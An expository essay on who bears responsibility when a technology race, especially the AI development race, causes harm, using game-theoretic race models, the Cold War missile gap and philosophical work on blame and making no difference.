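# Who Is Responsible When a Technology Race Does Harm

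## What a technology race is, and two senses of being responsible for it

A technology race is a contest to develop or deploy a technology in which each participant gains by being ahead, and so has reason to move faster or take more risk than it would alone. The best-known case is the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union. Firms race too, and economists have long studied their races for patents. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, adopts the economists' definition of a race as a competition in which the largest reward goes to the company that finishes first. It adds that a race can also be perpetual, with firms competing to stay ahead of one another and having an incentive to hurry as long as the gap between them stays small.

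The participants in a race are all those whose conduct keeps it going. They include the developers, the companies that supply them, the investors who fund them, governments, employees and citizens.

### Three laboratories

Suppose three laboratories are each about to release an AI system for hospitals. Without competitors, each would test for twelve weeks. But hospitals sign long contracts with whoever is first, so one laboratory cuts its testing to eight weeks. The second cuts to six and the third to four, and then the first two also cut to four. All three release in the same week, as they would have if they had all tested for twelve. Some months later, criminals exploit weaknesses in the systems to shut down hospital networks. The weaknesses differ from system to system, but the tenth week of testing would have revealed all of them.

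Each laboratory can truthfully say in its own defence that it wanted no harm and would have preferred that all three take twelve weeks. It can also say that if it alone had taken twelve weeks, the hospitals would have bought from the other two, and the criminals would have got in anyway.

The shutdown is a structural outcome, which means it results from many agents acting within shared rules and incentives, and can happen without any of them intending it. Askell and colleagues call the process that leads to it a race to the bottom on safety. Each company ends up in about the same position as if all had cooperated, but with a riskier product, so all are worse off by their own standards.

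One way to recognise a structural outcome is to ask whether it would have been much the same if a single agent had acted differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, point out that most discussion of AI risk concerns either misuse, where a less malicious user would have prevented the harm, or accidents, where a more careful engineer would have prevented it. In many other situations, changing one agent's behaviour would leave the level of risk much the same. They compare these situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving.

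A structural harm can still be one that somebody could have prevented. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a paper on how the AI field tests its models, borrows a distinction from the philosopher Maeve McKeown between pure structural injustice, which results from well-meant and seemingly unobjectionable conduct, and avoidable structural injustice, where powerful agents could change the structure but fail to. If a health ministry could have required twelve weeks of testing from all three laboratories, the shutdown was both structural and avoidable. Nor does competition always lower safety. Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, but Askell and colleagues argue that they don't routinely race to the bottom because regulation, liability and market forces already make them bear much of the cost of unsafe products. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that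 this kind of regulation is difficult outside the bounds of a sovereign state, so the remedy is harder to apply to a race between states.

There is little direct evidence on whether people behave like the three laboratories. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played a two-person race. In every round a player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more at once, but raised their chance of a setback if they went on to win or tie. A game lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round. The researchers set the maximum risk of a setback at 10, 60 or 90 percent. The results did not support the hypotheses they had registered in advance. Players did not choose Unsafe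 significantly less often at 90 percent than at 60, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices.

In analyses the researchers added afterwards, players were more likely to choose Unsafe just after the other player had. The finding in the title, about falling behind, is less certain. The effect of race position was statistically significant in the fullest model (p = 0.048) but not in a version that left out the players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). So the experiment gives some support to the idea that risk-taking spreads between rivals. It doesn't show how people choose when strangers would suffer the harm, because the setback fell only on the player who had taken the risk.

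### Blame, liability and forward-looking responsibility

The question "Who is responsible for the hospital shutdown?" is ambiguous. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) follow the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in distinguishing four senses of "responsible": being a cause of something, having a role with duties attached, being liable in law, and being morally responsible. Three notions are the most useful for analysing races.

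To be to blame is to be open to justified criticism for something one has already done. Porter and colleagues' conditions for blame are, in essence, that the agent was a cause of the outcome (not necessarily the only one), could in practice have chosen otherwise, could reasonably have foreseen the consequences, and fell short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care for others. A participant in a race can dispute nearly all of these. It can say that its rivals left it no real choice. If the technology is new, it can sometimes also say that it could not have foreseen the harm, because, as the philosophers van de Poel and Sand observe, some risks may be impossible to know about until they occur.

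Liability is a legal or moral duty to pay for or repair a harm, with or without blame. Legal liability requires that somebody has suffered harm, and Porter and colleagues stress that this makes it backward-looking. It does not always require fault. Under strict liability, an agent pays for harm that it neither intended nor could control, and under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs that its employees commit.

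Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to bring about or prevent something from now on, whoever was at fault. It usually leaves more choice about how to act than an ordinary duty does. *The Food Warden*, a study of who should answer for the safety of synthetic biology, uses the philosopher Robert Goodin's distinction between a duty, which prescribes an action, and a responsibility, which prescribes an outcome. "Test for twelve weeks before release" is a duty in Goodin's sense, while "Make sure that laboratories can afford to test for twelve weeks" is a responsibility.

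Any one of these can exist without the other two. If an engineer falsifies a test report the day before retiring, and a colleague catches it before release, the engineer is to blame, but there is no harm to pay for and no job left in which to do better. In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, the political philosopher Iris Marion Young (2005) gives an example of liability alone, in which an owner's property accidentally damages somebody else's. The owner has to pay but does not deserve reproach, and need do nothing more after paying. The third case comes from Young's main subject, the global clothing industry. Young argues that sweatshop workers share a responsibility to work against the conditions that exploit them, because they have the strongest interest in change and know things about the factories that outsiders do not. Since they are the victims, nobody could sensibly blame them or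 ask them to pay compensation.

Young groups blame and liability together under a "liability model" and contrasts it with a "social connection model", on which everyone who contributes to an unjust structure shares a forward-looking responsibility to change it. Young's concept of structural injustice is also narrower than that of a structural outcome. Structural injustice exists only where social processes put large categories of people under a systematic threat of domination or deprivation, while enabling others to dominate or prosper. A race that killed a thousand people at random could be a disaster without being a structural injustice in this sense.

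The backward and forward senses are connected in one way. Blame requires wrongdoing, and as *The Food Warden* explains, that wrongdoing may be the neglect of a forward-looking responsibility. A laboratory that does nothing this year about the conditions of the race may deserve blame for that next year, even if its conduct within the race was no worse than anyone else's.

### Two simple answers

When a race does harm that no participant chose and none could have prevented alone, who is responsible, and for what? The simplest answer is that each participant bears little blame, because the blame is divided among many contributors, each acting under pressure from the rest. This is a version of what philosophers call the problem of many hands. *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (2024), a paper on algorithms and social disadvantage, describes the extreme case, in which a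 causal chain produces injustice although there is no blameworthiness or liability at any point along it.

An equally simple reply is that the race gives every participant a duty to change the conditions that make everyone race. On this view, it hardly matters who is to blame for the last harm, because the pressure that led to it remains and will lead to another.

Both replies can be true, since one concerns past conduct and the other concerns what to do now. A company might deserve a small share of the blame for a disaster and still have a heavy duty to prevent the next one, because it has the power to do so. Young applies both kinds of responsibility to the clothing industry. Factory owners say that competitors constantly undercut them and that they are barely solvent. Young accepts that this is often true, but holds that those who break labour law should still be punished. Convicting them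 does not absolve the brands that order the clothes or the people who buy them, and Young thinks that for each factory that shuts, two more are likely to open elsewhere.

The claim that each contributor is less to blame when there are many is weaker than it seems. In *The Myth of Zero-Sum Responsibility*, Levy and Savulescu (2023), writing about ill-health, deny that responsibility is a fixed quantity to be divided among people. They imagine a thief who succeeds only because a disgruntled employee has switched off the shop's alarm, hoping that someone would break in. The thief is no less to blame than one who robs a shop with no alarm, and the employee is to blame as well. The example only partly applies to races, because the thief and the employee both wanted the theft, whereas the three laboratories wanted no harm and acted under pressure. But it does show that having many contributors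 is not enough by itself to reduce each one's blame. If the laboratories are less to blame than the thief, the reason must be the pressure they were under or what they could not have known.

The same mixture was present in a real accident in 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the car detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Porter and colleagues report that only the safety driver, who had certainly been negligent, was held criminally liable, and that prosecutors did not charge Uber's self-driving division. There is a good case that the company was also at fault, but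 punishing both would have left the next team of engineers with much the same reasons to turn off a brake.

### The participants in the AI race

As of December 2026 the leading American developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, build the most capable models and so set the pace that others try to match. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (September 2026), Connor Martin describes them as being in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, with each unwilling to slow down without some assurance that the others will not take advantage. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu shorten whatever lead the Americans have by releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag of open models behind closed ones at about four months, and Cloutier, Kan and colleagues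 (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged two Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, capable of many of the tasks on which Anthropic had built its revenue. Chip and cloud suppliers such as Nvidia and Microsoft provide the computing power. They gain when models are cheap and widely used, as the Chinese columnist 心怡 (2026) pointed out in *资本开支越大，领先窗口越短* after Nvidia's chief executive published an open letter in favour of open weights. Investors provide the money, and Martin cites a projection that capital spending on AI could reach 2.5 percent of American GDP in 2027. Investors also penalise delay, and AI shares fell in the days after the heads of the American companies called for a slowdown. Governments set the legal requirements for developers, and some have staked national standing on the result. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, describes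 an American bet on leadership through the most advanced models. Employees design and train the systems, and some have warned the public about them. Citizens use and pay for the products, and in democracies they choose the governments.

### What an assessment has to settle

To work out what these participants are responsible for, we first need to ask what kind of race it is, and whether it is a race at all, since a developer that could have slowed down without losing much cannot use competition as an excuse. We then need to ask whether one participant's restraint would have changed anything, or would change anything now. Blame for past harm depends partly on the answer, and the law has its own ways of dividing liability among many contributors. The next questions are which people and organisations must work to change the conditions of the race, how demanding that task is for each, and what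 each must do in the meantime while its rivals keep racing. Researchers, employees and citizens need separate treatment here because their power over the race is so different from a company's or a government's. Only after answering these questions can we judge whether a participant has done its part, for instance whether developers met any of their responsibility through their 2026 pledges to pace their progress. Practice need not follow this order, since a government can start changing the conditions of a race long before anyone has worked out who was to blame for the last accident.

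## Finding out what kind of race it is

Two laboratories can both be racing reluctantly and still face different choices. If a laboratory would gain by racing even if it were certain that its rival would hold back, promises between the two will do little, and we can fairly ask it to accept rules that change the rewards. If it would hold back once it was sure its rival would too, it mainly lacks information, and we can ask it to seek information about its rival and share its own. If its rival is barely racing, it should have checked how hard the rival was racing. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps to separate these cases.

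### Two laboratories and four outcomes

Suppose laboratories A and B must each choose either to restrain (test for the full twelve weeks) or to race. The numbers below show how good each outcome is by each laboratory's own standards, counting everything it cares about. A's number comes first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | −4, 4 |
| A races | 4, −4 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and −4 by restraining. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. This is the prisoner's dilemma: both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both restrained. Exchanging promises does not solve this, because a laboratory that fully believed its rival's promise would do best by breaking its own.

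The payoff of a lone racer could fall from 4 to 2, for example if a regulator fines it or some hospitals refuse to buy a system tested for only four weeks. A then prefers to restrain if B restrains, since 3 is more than 2, but still prefers to race if B races. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt. It has two Nash equilibria, meaning outcomes from which no player gains by changing course alone. In one both restrain, and in the other both race.

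Askell and colleagues give a general condition for how confident A must be that B will restrain before A should restrain too. If p is the probability that B restrains, A should restrain when 3p − 4(1 − p) is greater than 2p + 1(1 − p), which simplifies to p greater than 5/6. A laboratory that is 80 percent confident in its rival should therefore still race. From the outside, it looks just like a laboratory in a prisoner's dilemma, where the same calculation gives a threshold of 5/4, which no probability can reach.

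If each laboratory's payoff when both race were −5, which is worse than its payoff for restraining alone, the game would be Chicken. Each laboratory would then want its rival to believe that it would never back down. More trust would do harm, because a laboratory that expects its rival to show restraint does best by racing. In a fourth game, Deadlock, both players would rather both race than both show restraint.

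The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han used Deadlock payoffs in each round, giving each player 2 if both chose Unsafe and 1 if both chose Safe. Over a whole game, however, the risk of a setback could make two Safe players better off than two Unsafe ones. Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 each, while two who always chose Unsafe could expect 68 multiplied by the chance of escaping the setback. That came to about 61 when the maximum risk was 10 percent, but only 27 at 60 percent and 7 at 90 percent. The same rules therefore created a dilemma only at the higher risks.

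People often use a situation's topic to decide which game it is. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of how AI models act in strategic situations, matches capability races to the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. This is reasonable for test scenarios, because the writer can set the payoffs. In one scenario, a defence minister's best outcome is to accelerate work on autonomous weapons while the rival state limits its own. In a real race, we have to find out what the payoffs are.

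### Fear and false belief

A race can also start between parties that do not want to get ahead. Suppose two states would each prefer that neither build a new weapon, but neither can see into the other's laboratories. One builds a few as a precaution. The other cannot tell whether this is a precaution or preparation for an attack, so it builds some too, which seems to confirm the first state's fear. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which what one side does to make itself safer makes the other less safe. In terms of the payoff table, it is often an assurance game in which each player's precautions keep lowering the other's p. It is fair to ask such states to choose the least threatening forms of protection and to let others see what they are doing.

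Sometimes the rival's lead is mostly imagined. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Late that year the CIA forecast 100 Soviet ICBMs by 1960, and US Air Force intelligence forecast 500. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, by Greg Thielmann, reports that the Soviets had deployed two by the end of 1960. The first American ICBM had become operational in September 1959, four months before the first Soviet one, and the United States never had fewer ICBMs than the Soviet Union during the years of the supposed "missile gap".

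The estimates were slow to come down. In June 1961 the official American figure was still 50 to 100 operational Soviet launchers. Estimates within the government ranged from "a few" to 125, according to a memorandum of early September published by the State Department. Later that month a new *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961), also published by the State Department, cut the figure to 10 to 25. The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented and put it at about 50.

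*Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a history by Bird and Bird for the CIA and the Kennedy Library, traces the mistake to Soviet secrecy, poor intelligence, Soviet boasting and biased analysis. The Air Force, which stood to gain most from an exaggerated threat, made the highest estimates. The Army and Navy made much lower ones, but even those turned out too high. Until January 1960 the Defense Department told Congress how many missiles the Soviets could build, but not how many they probably would. Analysts also had to prove that there were no missiles in places they had never seen. Spy planes could not cover enough ground, and President Eisenhower stopped their flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy. Only satellites, which first returned usable pictures in August 1960, and a well-placed Soviet informant settled the matter.

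By then the United States had started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes. The rivalry was real. The September 1961 estimate also included 250 to 300 Soviet launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe, and forecast that ICBM numbers would grow quickly after 1962. But the belief that America was behind was false. Officials who accepted the forecasts in 1958 had a fair excuse, because nobody had good evidence. The excuse is weaker for those who chose the highest figure when lower ones were available. Thielmann thinks John F. Kennedy did this while running for president, though he also thinks it is hard to reach firm conclusions about motives.

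### What makes a race more dangerous

The payoff table takes the danger of a race as given. To see where the danger comes from, we need a model in which it depends on the participants' choices. The best-known is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models a race to build the first powerful AI.

There are n teams. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability equal to the winner's s, and otherwise it causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.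 The larger µ is, the more the race is decided by skill rather than by cutting corners.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and if it wins, disaster is now slightly more likely. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. The formulas for the other cases are longer, but they give the following risks of disaster when µ is 1.

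| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always helps. More teams usually make things worse, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the winner of a large field is unlikely to be weak.

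In every row, the race is safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak has reason to take risks. When all capabilities are known, the leading team takes just enough precautions that the second team has no reason to compete, so if the two are close, the leader takes hardly any. At the lower enmity, however, knowing everyone's capability is safer than knowing only one's own, so more knowledge does not always add danger.

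The first row has the structure of the prisoner's dilemma. If both teams took full precautions, each would have a one in two chance of building a successful AI. At the equilibrium each still wins half the time, but half of those wins end in disaster, so each team's chance of success falls to one in four. No team in the model is reckless by temperament, but enmity is partly an attitude, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce it by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging into joint projects. A participant that spends years describing its rival's success as a catastrophe helps to set the level of enmity, e.

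### What later models change

Armstrong and colleagues have each team choose once. *To regulate or not* (2019), by Han and colleagues, spreads the race over many rounds. In each round, teams share the income from their products in proportion to their speed, but an unsafe team may be found out and earn nothing. Suppose that working unsafely makes a team 50 percent faster. Against one safe rival, it earns 60 percent of the round's income instead of the 50 percent it would earn by working safely. A one in six chance of being found out cancels that gain, leaving aside the cost of safe work and the prize at the end. Teams face this risk in many rounds of a long race, but in a short race the final prize can be worth more than all the income earned along the way.

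The gap between the participants also matters. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model two states that can deploy a dangerous technology now or wait until they understand it better. When enmity is moderate or the gap is large, the lagging state waits unless it catches up. When enmity is high and the gap is smaller, the lagging state cuts corners, and the shared risk falls if it catches up, so a close race is sometimes safer. They also find that making a technology somewhat safer can fail to reduce the risk, because states respond by deploying versions they would otherwise have left alone.

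Much depends on how bad it is to lose. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a leading and a trailing country that choose between a moratorium and a race. In a safe race, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. W plays the same role as enmity in the older model, but it measures the prize rather than the contestants' feelings. If W is small, losing safely is nearly as good as winning, so neither country has much reason to risk disaster to win.

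*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents the model that bears most directly on the AI companies. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a standstill to full speed. Safety research advances steadily but more slowly than a firm at full speed. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, there is some chance of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Pacing, in this model, means advancing only as fast as safety does.

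If the risk is low enough, the only stable outcome from a level start is that both firms race. At moderate risk, racing and pacing are both stable. At high risk, racing for ever is no longer stable, because the leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

The middle case is an assurance game. In one of the numerical examples, each firm gets 0.345 if both race from a level start and 0.4 if they pace together. If a firm with a small lead slows down to let the other catch up, finds that the other keeps racing, and then resumes racing itself, it gets 0.340, about 1.5 percent less than if both had raced from a level start. This loss is far smaller than the −4 in the payoff table because the firm can change its mind. The parameters are invented, and a real leader might lose more, but the example shows that the loss from holding back depends a good deal on how long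 a firm must do so before it learns what its rival will do.

In the low-risk case, both firms earn more by racing, so the race is a Deadlock and neither firm is trapped in it. But Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits as the cost of a disaster, so a risk that is low by that measure could be far too high for everybody else. Firms in this position cannot claim that they would all rather slow down. If the public wants them to slow down, somebody outside the race will probably have to make them.

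Fudenberg and Koh also reach a different result about information. They assume that each firm sees its rival's capability only when a product comes out, some time after the rival developed it internally. At moderate risk, a longer delay makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build a lasting lead before its rival notices. This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' result, because the teams in their model each make a single choice and cannot react to each other. Openness supports restraint when rivals can see a breach and respond to it, but otherwise it may only let the leader see how little safety it can get away with.

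### Five things that make cooperation likelier

Askell and colleagues identify five factors that give a company more reason to develop AI responsibly when it expects others to do likewise. Each corresponds to a quantity in the two-laboratory example:

- high trust, which is a larger p;
- shared upside, or more than 3 for restraint by both;
- low exposure, or a smaller loss than −4 for restraining alone;
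- low advantage, or less than 4 for racing alone;
- shared downside, or less than 1 when both race.

Which remedy helps depends on the kind of race. In the assurance game, A has to be 83 percent sure that B will show restraint before doing the same. If an insurance scheme raised the payoff of a lone restrainer from −4 to 0, 50 percent would be enough. In the prisoner's dilemma the same scheme would achieve nothing, because a laboratory certain of its rival's restraint would still get 4 by racing and only 3 by holding back. The first task there is to bring the reward for racing alone below the reward for mutual restraint, which regulation, liability and cautious customers can all do. Askell and colleagues mention the American nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose inspections people generally consider more successful than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme,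 perhaps because a government regulator with real sanctions backs them.

Modelling the race as a game played only once also makes it look worse than it is. Companies deal with each other repeatedly, so a laboratory that races can expect others to retaliate later, and a repeated prisoner's dilemma may have payoffs more like those of an assurance game. Askell and colleagues add that if AI progress is so fast that one lead could be decisive, there may be no later round in which to retaliate. This qualification matters more now than it did in 2019.

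### Telling the types apart

Nobody can look up a company's payoffs, and what its leaders say about them is weak evidence. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for pacing, and as Fudenberg and Koh report, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. If they were sincere, the race is not a Deadlock. But laboratories prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing in both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, so we can't tell from their statements which of the two it is. Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, Connor Martin describes companies as being in a kind of prisoner's dilemma and unwilling to slow down without some assurance about the others. That description fits the assurance game better, because no assurance would be enough in a strict prisoner's dilemma.

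Conduct is more informative, especially what a participant does when a rival holds back. A laboratory that uses the extra weeks for testing probably has assurance-game payoffs, while one that brings its launch forward probably does not. Whether the laboratory hurried when no rival was near also matters. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into impatience for returns, the part of the hazard that falls on others, and the contest itself. Only the last of these supports a company's claim that its rivals made it hurry.

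Another sign is how long a lead lasts. Where customers sign long contracts or find it hard to switch, racing while others hold back is very profitable, and a prisoner's dilemma is likely. Askell and colleagues point out that companies entering a market late can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and that some scholars think this often outweighs the advantage of being first. What a participant asks for is also evidence. One that wants restraint but cannot trust itself or others to keep a promise should welcome penalties that bind everyone, including itself, while one that needs only assurance that others will hold back may be content with inspections. Resistance to both suggests that it likes the race as it is. A request for regulation is weaker evidence, because rules can also protect established firms, as critics of pacing have warned.

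Claims about the rival, including claims about the size of America's lead over China, need the same scrutiny as the missile forecasts. That means checking whether anyone has observed what the rival is doing or only worked out what it could do, and whether whoever made the estimate gains from a frightening answer. The participants may also be playing different games. If A has assurance-game payoffs and B has prisoner's dilemma payoffs, B will race whatever A does, and A, knowing this, will race too.

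If we mistake an assurance game for a prisoner's dilemma, we excuse too much. Suppose A is in an assurance game, is 70 percent sure that B won't race, and races. If we took this for a prisoner's dilemma, we would conclude that nothing A could have learned or revealed would have made a difference, and that its only fault was being in the race. But A was about 13 percentage points short of the confidence it needed to hold back. It could have tried to close that gap by offering to open its test records if B did the same, or by waiting a week to see what B would do. If it tried neither, we can blame it for that, even if racing was sensible given what it knew.

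The opposite mistake is to ask too much of A. Suppose the payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma and a critic urges A to set an example by restraining itself. B will still race unless A's example moves it or both laboratories ask what they should do together instead of what each should do alone. If B races, it gets 4, A gets −4, and the hospitals buy the system that was tested for four weeks. A would have good reason to refuse the critic's request, but much less reason to reject or lobby against a rule requiring both laboratories to test for twelve weeks.

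## Asking whether one participant's restraint would change anything

Participants in a race often defend themselves by saying that if they don't build the technology, someone else will. The philosopher Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* discusses this defence. His main example is a scientist who takes a job improving chemical weapons. He agrees that it would be better if nobody did this research, but points out, correctly, that somebody else will take the job if he refuses. Glover observes that people could defend almost any wicked job in this way, since there will always be someone willing to be a hired killer or to run a gas chamber. Few of us would accept the defence from them, but it is hard to say what is wrong with it if we judge acts mainly by their consequences.

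### Three claims in one sentence

"If we don't build it, someone else will" can mean three different things, and each needs different evidence.

The claim that one participant's restraint would change nothing can mean that the harm would happen anyway, sooner or later. To show this, a participant has to name who would step in and show that they have the skill, money and customers to do it. The participant also has to show that the replacement would be at least as harmful. In the hospital example, laboratory A can show this easily, because two rivals already sell systems that are just as badly tested. A company that points to a rival abroad has more to prove, including that the rival could build the technology without copying the company's own work.

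The sentence can also mean that the harm would happen just as soon. The main evidence for this stronger claim is how far behind the next participant is. Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months, which gives a rough idea of the delay if all the closed developers stopped. The real delay would probably be longer, since followers learn from leaders. If only one of several closely matched companies stopped, the delay might be much shorter. How much a delay is worth depends on what people do with it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that even an extra year or two for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what their developers intend, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Anyone who believes this can't treat a delay as worthless when deciding whether to hold back.

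Finally, the sentence can mean that the harm would be worse without us. To show this, a participant needs evidence that it is more careful than whoever would take its place, and that its presence doesn't cancel the benefit by making the others hurry. This claim is hard to reconcile with the other two. If the harm would be the same without a company, its carefulness achieves nothing either. A company that says its presence lowers the risk has accepted that its conduct affects the risk, and so might be raising it.

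### Harms too small to notice

Most philosophical work on making no difference concerns harms with hundreds to millions of contributors. Glover imagines a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch, each with a hundred beans. A hundred bandits arrive, and each steals one villager's plateful. A week later the bandits return with moral doubts, so each takes just one bean from every plate. Nobody can notice the loss of a single bean, so every bandit leaves believing he has harmed no one, although the villagers are as hungry as they were the week before.

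Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, a contribution too small to notice counts as a fraction of the noticeable harm, not as zero. He doesn't apply this "principle of divisibility" where there is a sharp threshold, such as in an election. If a vote doesn't change who wins, the reasons for casting it must be something other than its effect on the result.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a similar case, the Harmless Torturers. Each of a thousand torturers presses a button that very slightly increases the suffering of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the effect of one button, but together the torturers cause severe pain. Parfit thinks that each acts as wrongly as if he had tortured one victim from start to finish. This may be because each torturer adds a tiny amount to the pain of a thousand people, which adds up to a lot of pain. Parfit prefers the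 explanation that each does wrong as a member of a group that together inflicts the pain, because many people doubt that a pain can get worse without the sufferer noticing.

Parfit lists five "mistakes in moral mathematics". One is to ignore effects that nobody can notice. Another is to credit each person with an equal share of what a group achieves. Suppose four people are enough to rescue a hundred trapped miners. By this reasoning, a fifth who joins them could claim credit for saving twenty lives, but would do more good by going elsewhere and saving ten people. Yet another mistake is to look only at the effects of single acts. If two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him, neither shot makes a difference to whether he dies, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither shooter did wrong.

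So a rescuer whose help would make no difference should go elsewhere, but a killer whose shot made no difference has still done wrong. Parfit argues that the killer did wrong because he belongs to the smallest group whose members could have prevented the death by all acting differently. Here that group is all three laboratories, because if even one of them had kept to four weeks, the hospitals would have bought its system. Laboratory A may therefore have acted wrongly even if its own restraint would have changed nothing. We can use Parfit's argument to help judge blame, but not to predict what restraint would achieve.

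In *It's Not My Fault*, Sinnott-Armstrong (2005) surveys the moral principles that might require individuals to reduce their greenhouse gas emissions and finds none that he can defend. He considers a Sunday drive for fun in a car that burns a lot of petrol, and argues that climate change would be just as bad without it. In a passage that the philosopher Sandberg quotes, he recommends enjoying the drive while working to change the law.

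### Small chances of large effects

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues that many acts that seem to make no difference have a small chance of making a big one. If a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25, most purchases don't affect the orders, but every 25th triggers a new crate. A shopper who doesn't know how many chickens the butcher has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of causing the farm to raise and kill 25 more, which averages out to one chicken per purchase. Kagan rejects dividing the total harm into equal shares, because we can't infer what difference a person's act makes from the fact that they belong to a group that does harm.

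Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, replies that we usually know more than Kagan's shopper does. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next. By Kagan's reasoning, a customer who buys one shirt should expect to cause about one more to be printed. But there is almost no chance that the customer will buy the 18,001st shirt, so the expected effect is close to zero. The chance of making a difference depends partly on the number of contributors, but usually much more on how far the current total is from the tipping point.

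Julia Nefsky objects that there may be no tipping point. In a passage that Vance (2025) quotes, she argues that the boundaries between outcomes are sometimes vague, so no single act can be the trigger. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong likewise compare driving a car once for pleasure to plucking one hair, which doesn't make anyone balder.

Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, thinks a small contribution can help without being what makes the difference. She uses an example of Parfit's in which ten thousand people can each pour a pint of water into a cart for ten thousand thirsty men. One pint gives each man about a drop, which he would not notice, but she thinks adding it can still make progress towards relieving their thirst. Not every small contribution helps in this way. If granola bars cost four dollars and two people have put fifteen dollars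 into a machine that gives no change, a third person's quarter does nothing for the hungry hikers they are trying to feed.

In *What is the point of helping?*, Fanciullo argues that Nefsky's account goes wrong in some cases and doubts that it identifies a real reason to act. Nye (2024) argues that on any good account, our reasons to contribute should be proportional to the benefits we can expect.

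For races, the most useful part of Nefsky's work may be her distinction between open and closed cases. A case is open if the outcome still depends on what people do. It would be closed if, for example, a machine were certain to fill the water cart whatever anyone gave. Anyone who says "If we don't build it, someone else will" is claiming that the case is closed. Nefsky treats closed cases as a separate problem, about whether we should avoid being a cause of a harm that is coming anyway. But a participant in a race has to show that the harm is coming anyway before it can raise that problem.

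### Five contributors instead of millions

When five companies build most of the world's leading AI systems, the puzzles about unnoticeable contributions mostly disappear. Sinnott-Armstrong's argument relies on the emissions from one car trip being tiny compared with the world's, but the contribution of one of five leading developers is not tiny. A single customer's subscription is more like the car trip, because it makes up a very small part of a developer's revenue.

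A company's restraint can have a real effect that nobody can see, such as lowering the risk of catastrophe from 10 percent to 9.5. Parfit accepts that someone could plausibly deny that an unnoticeable benefit is a benefit, but not that a very small chance is a chance.

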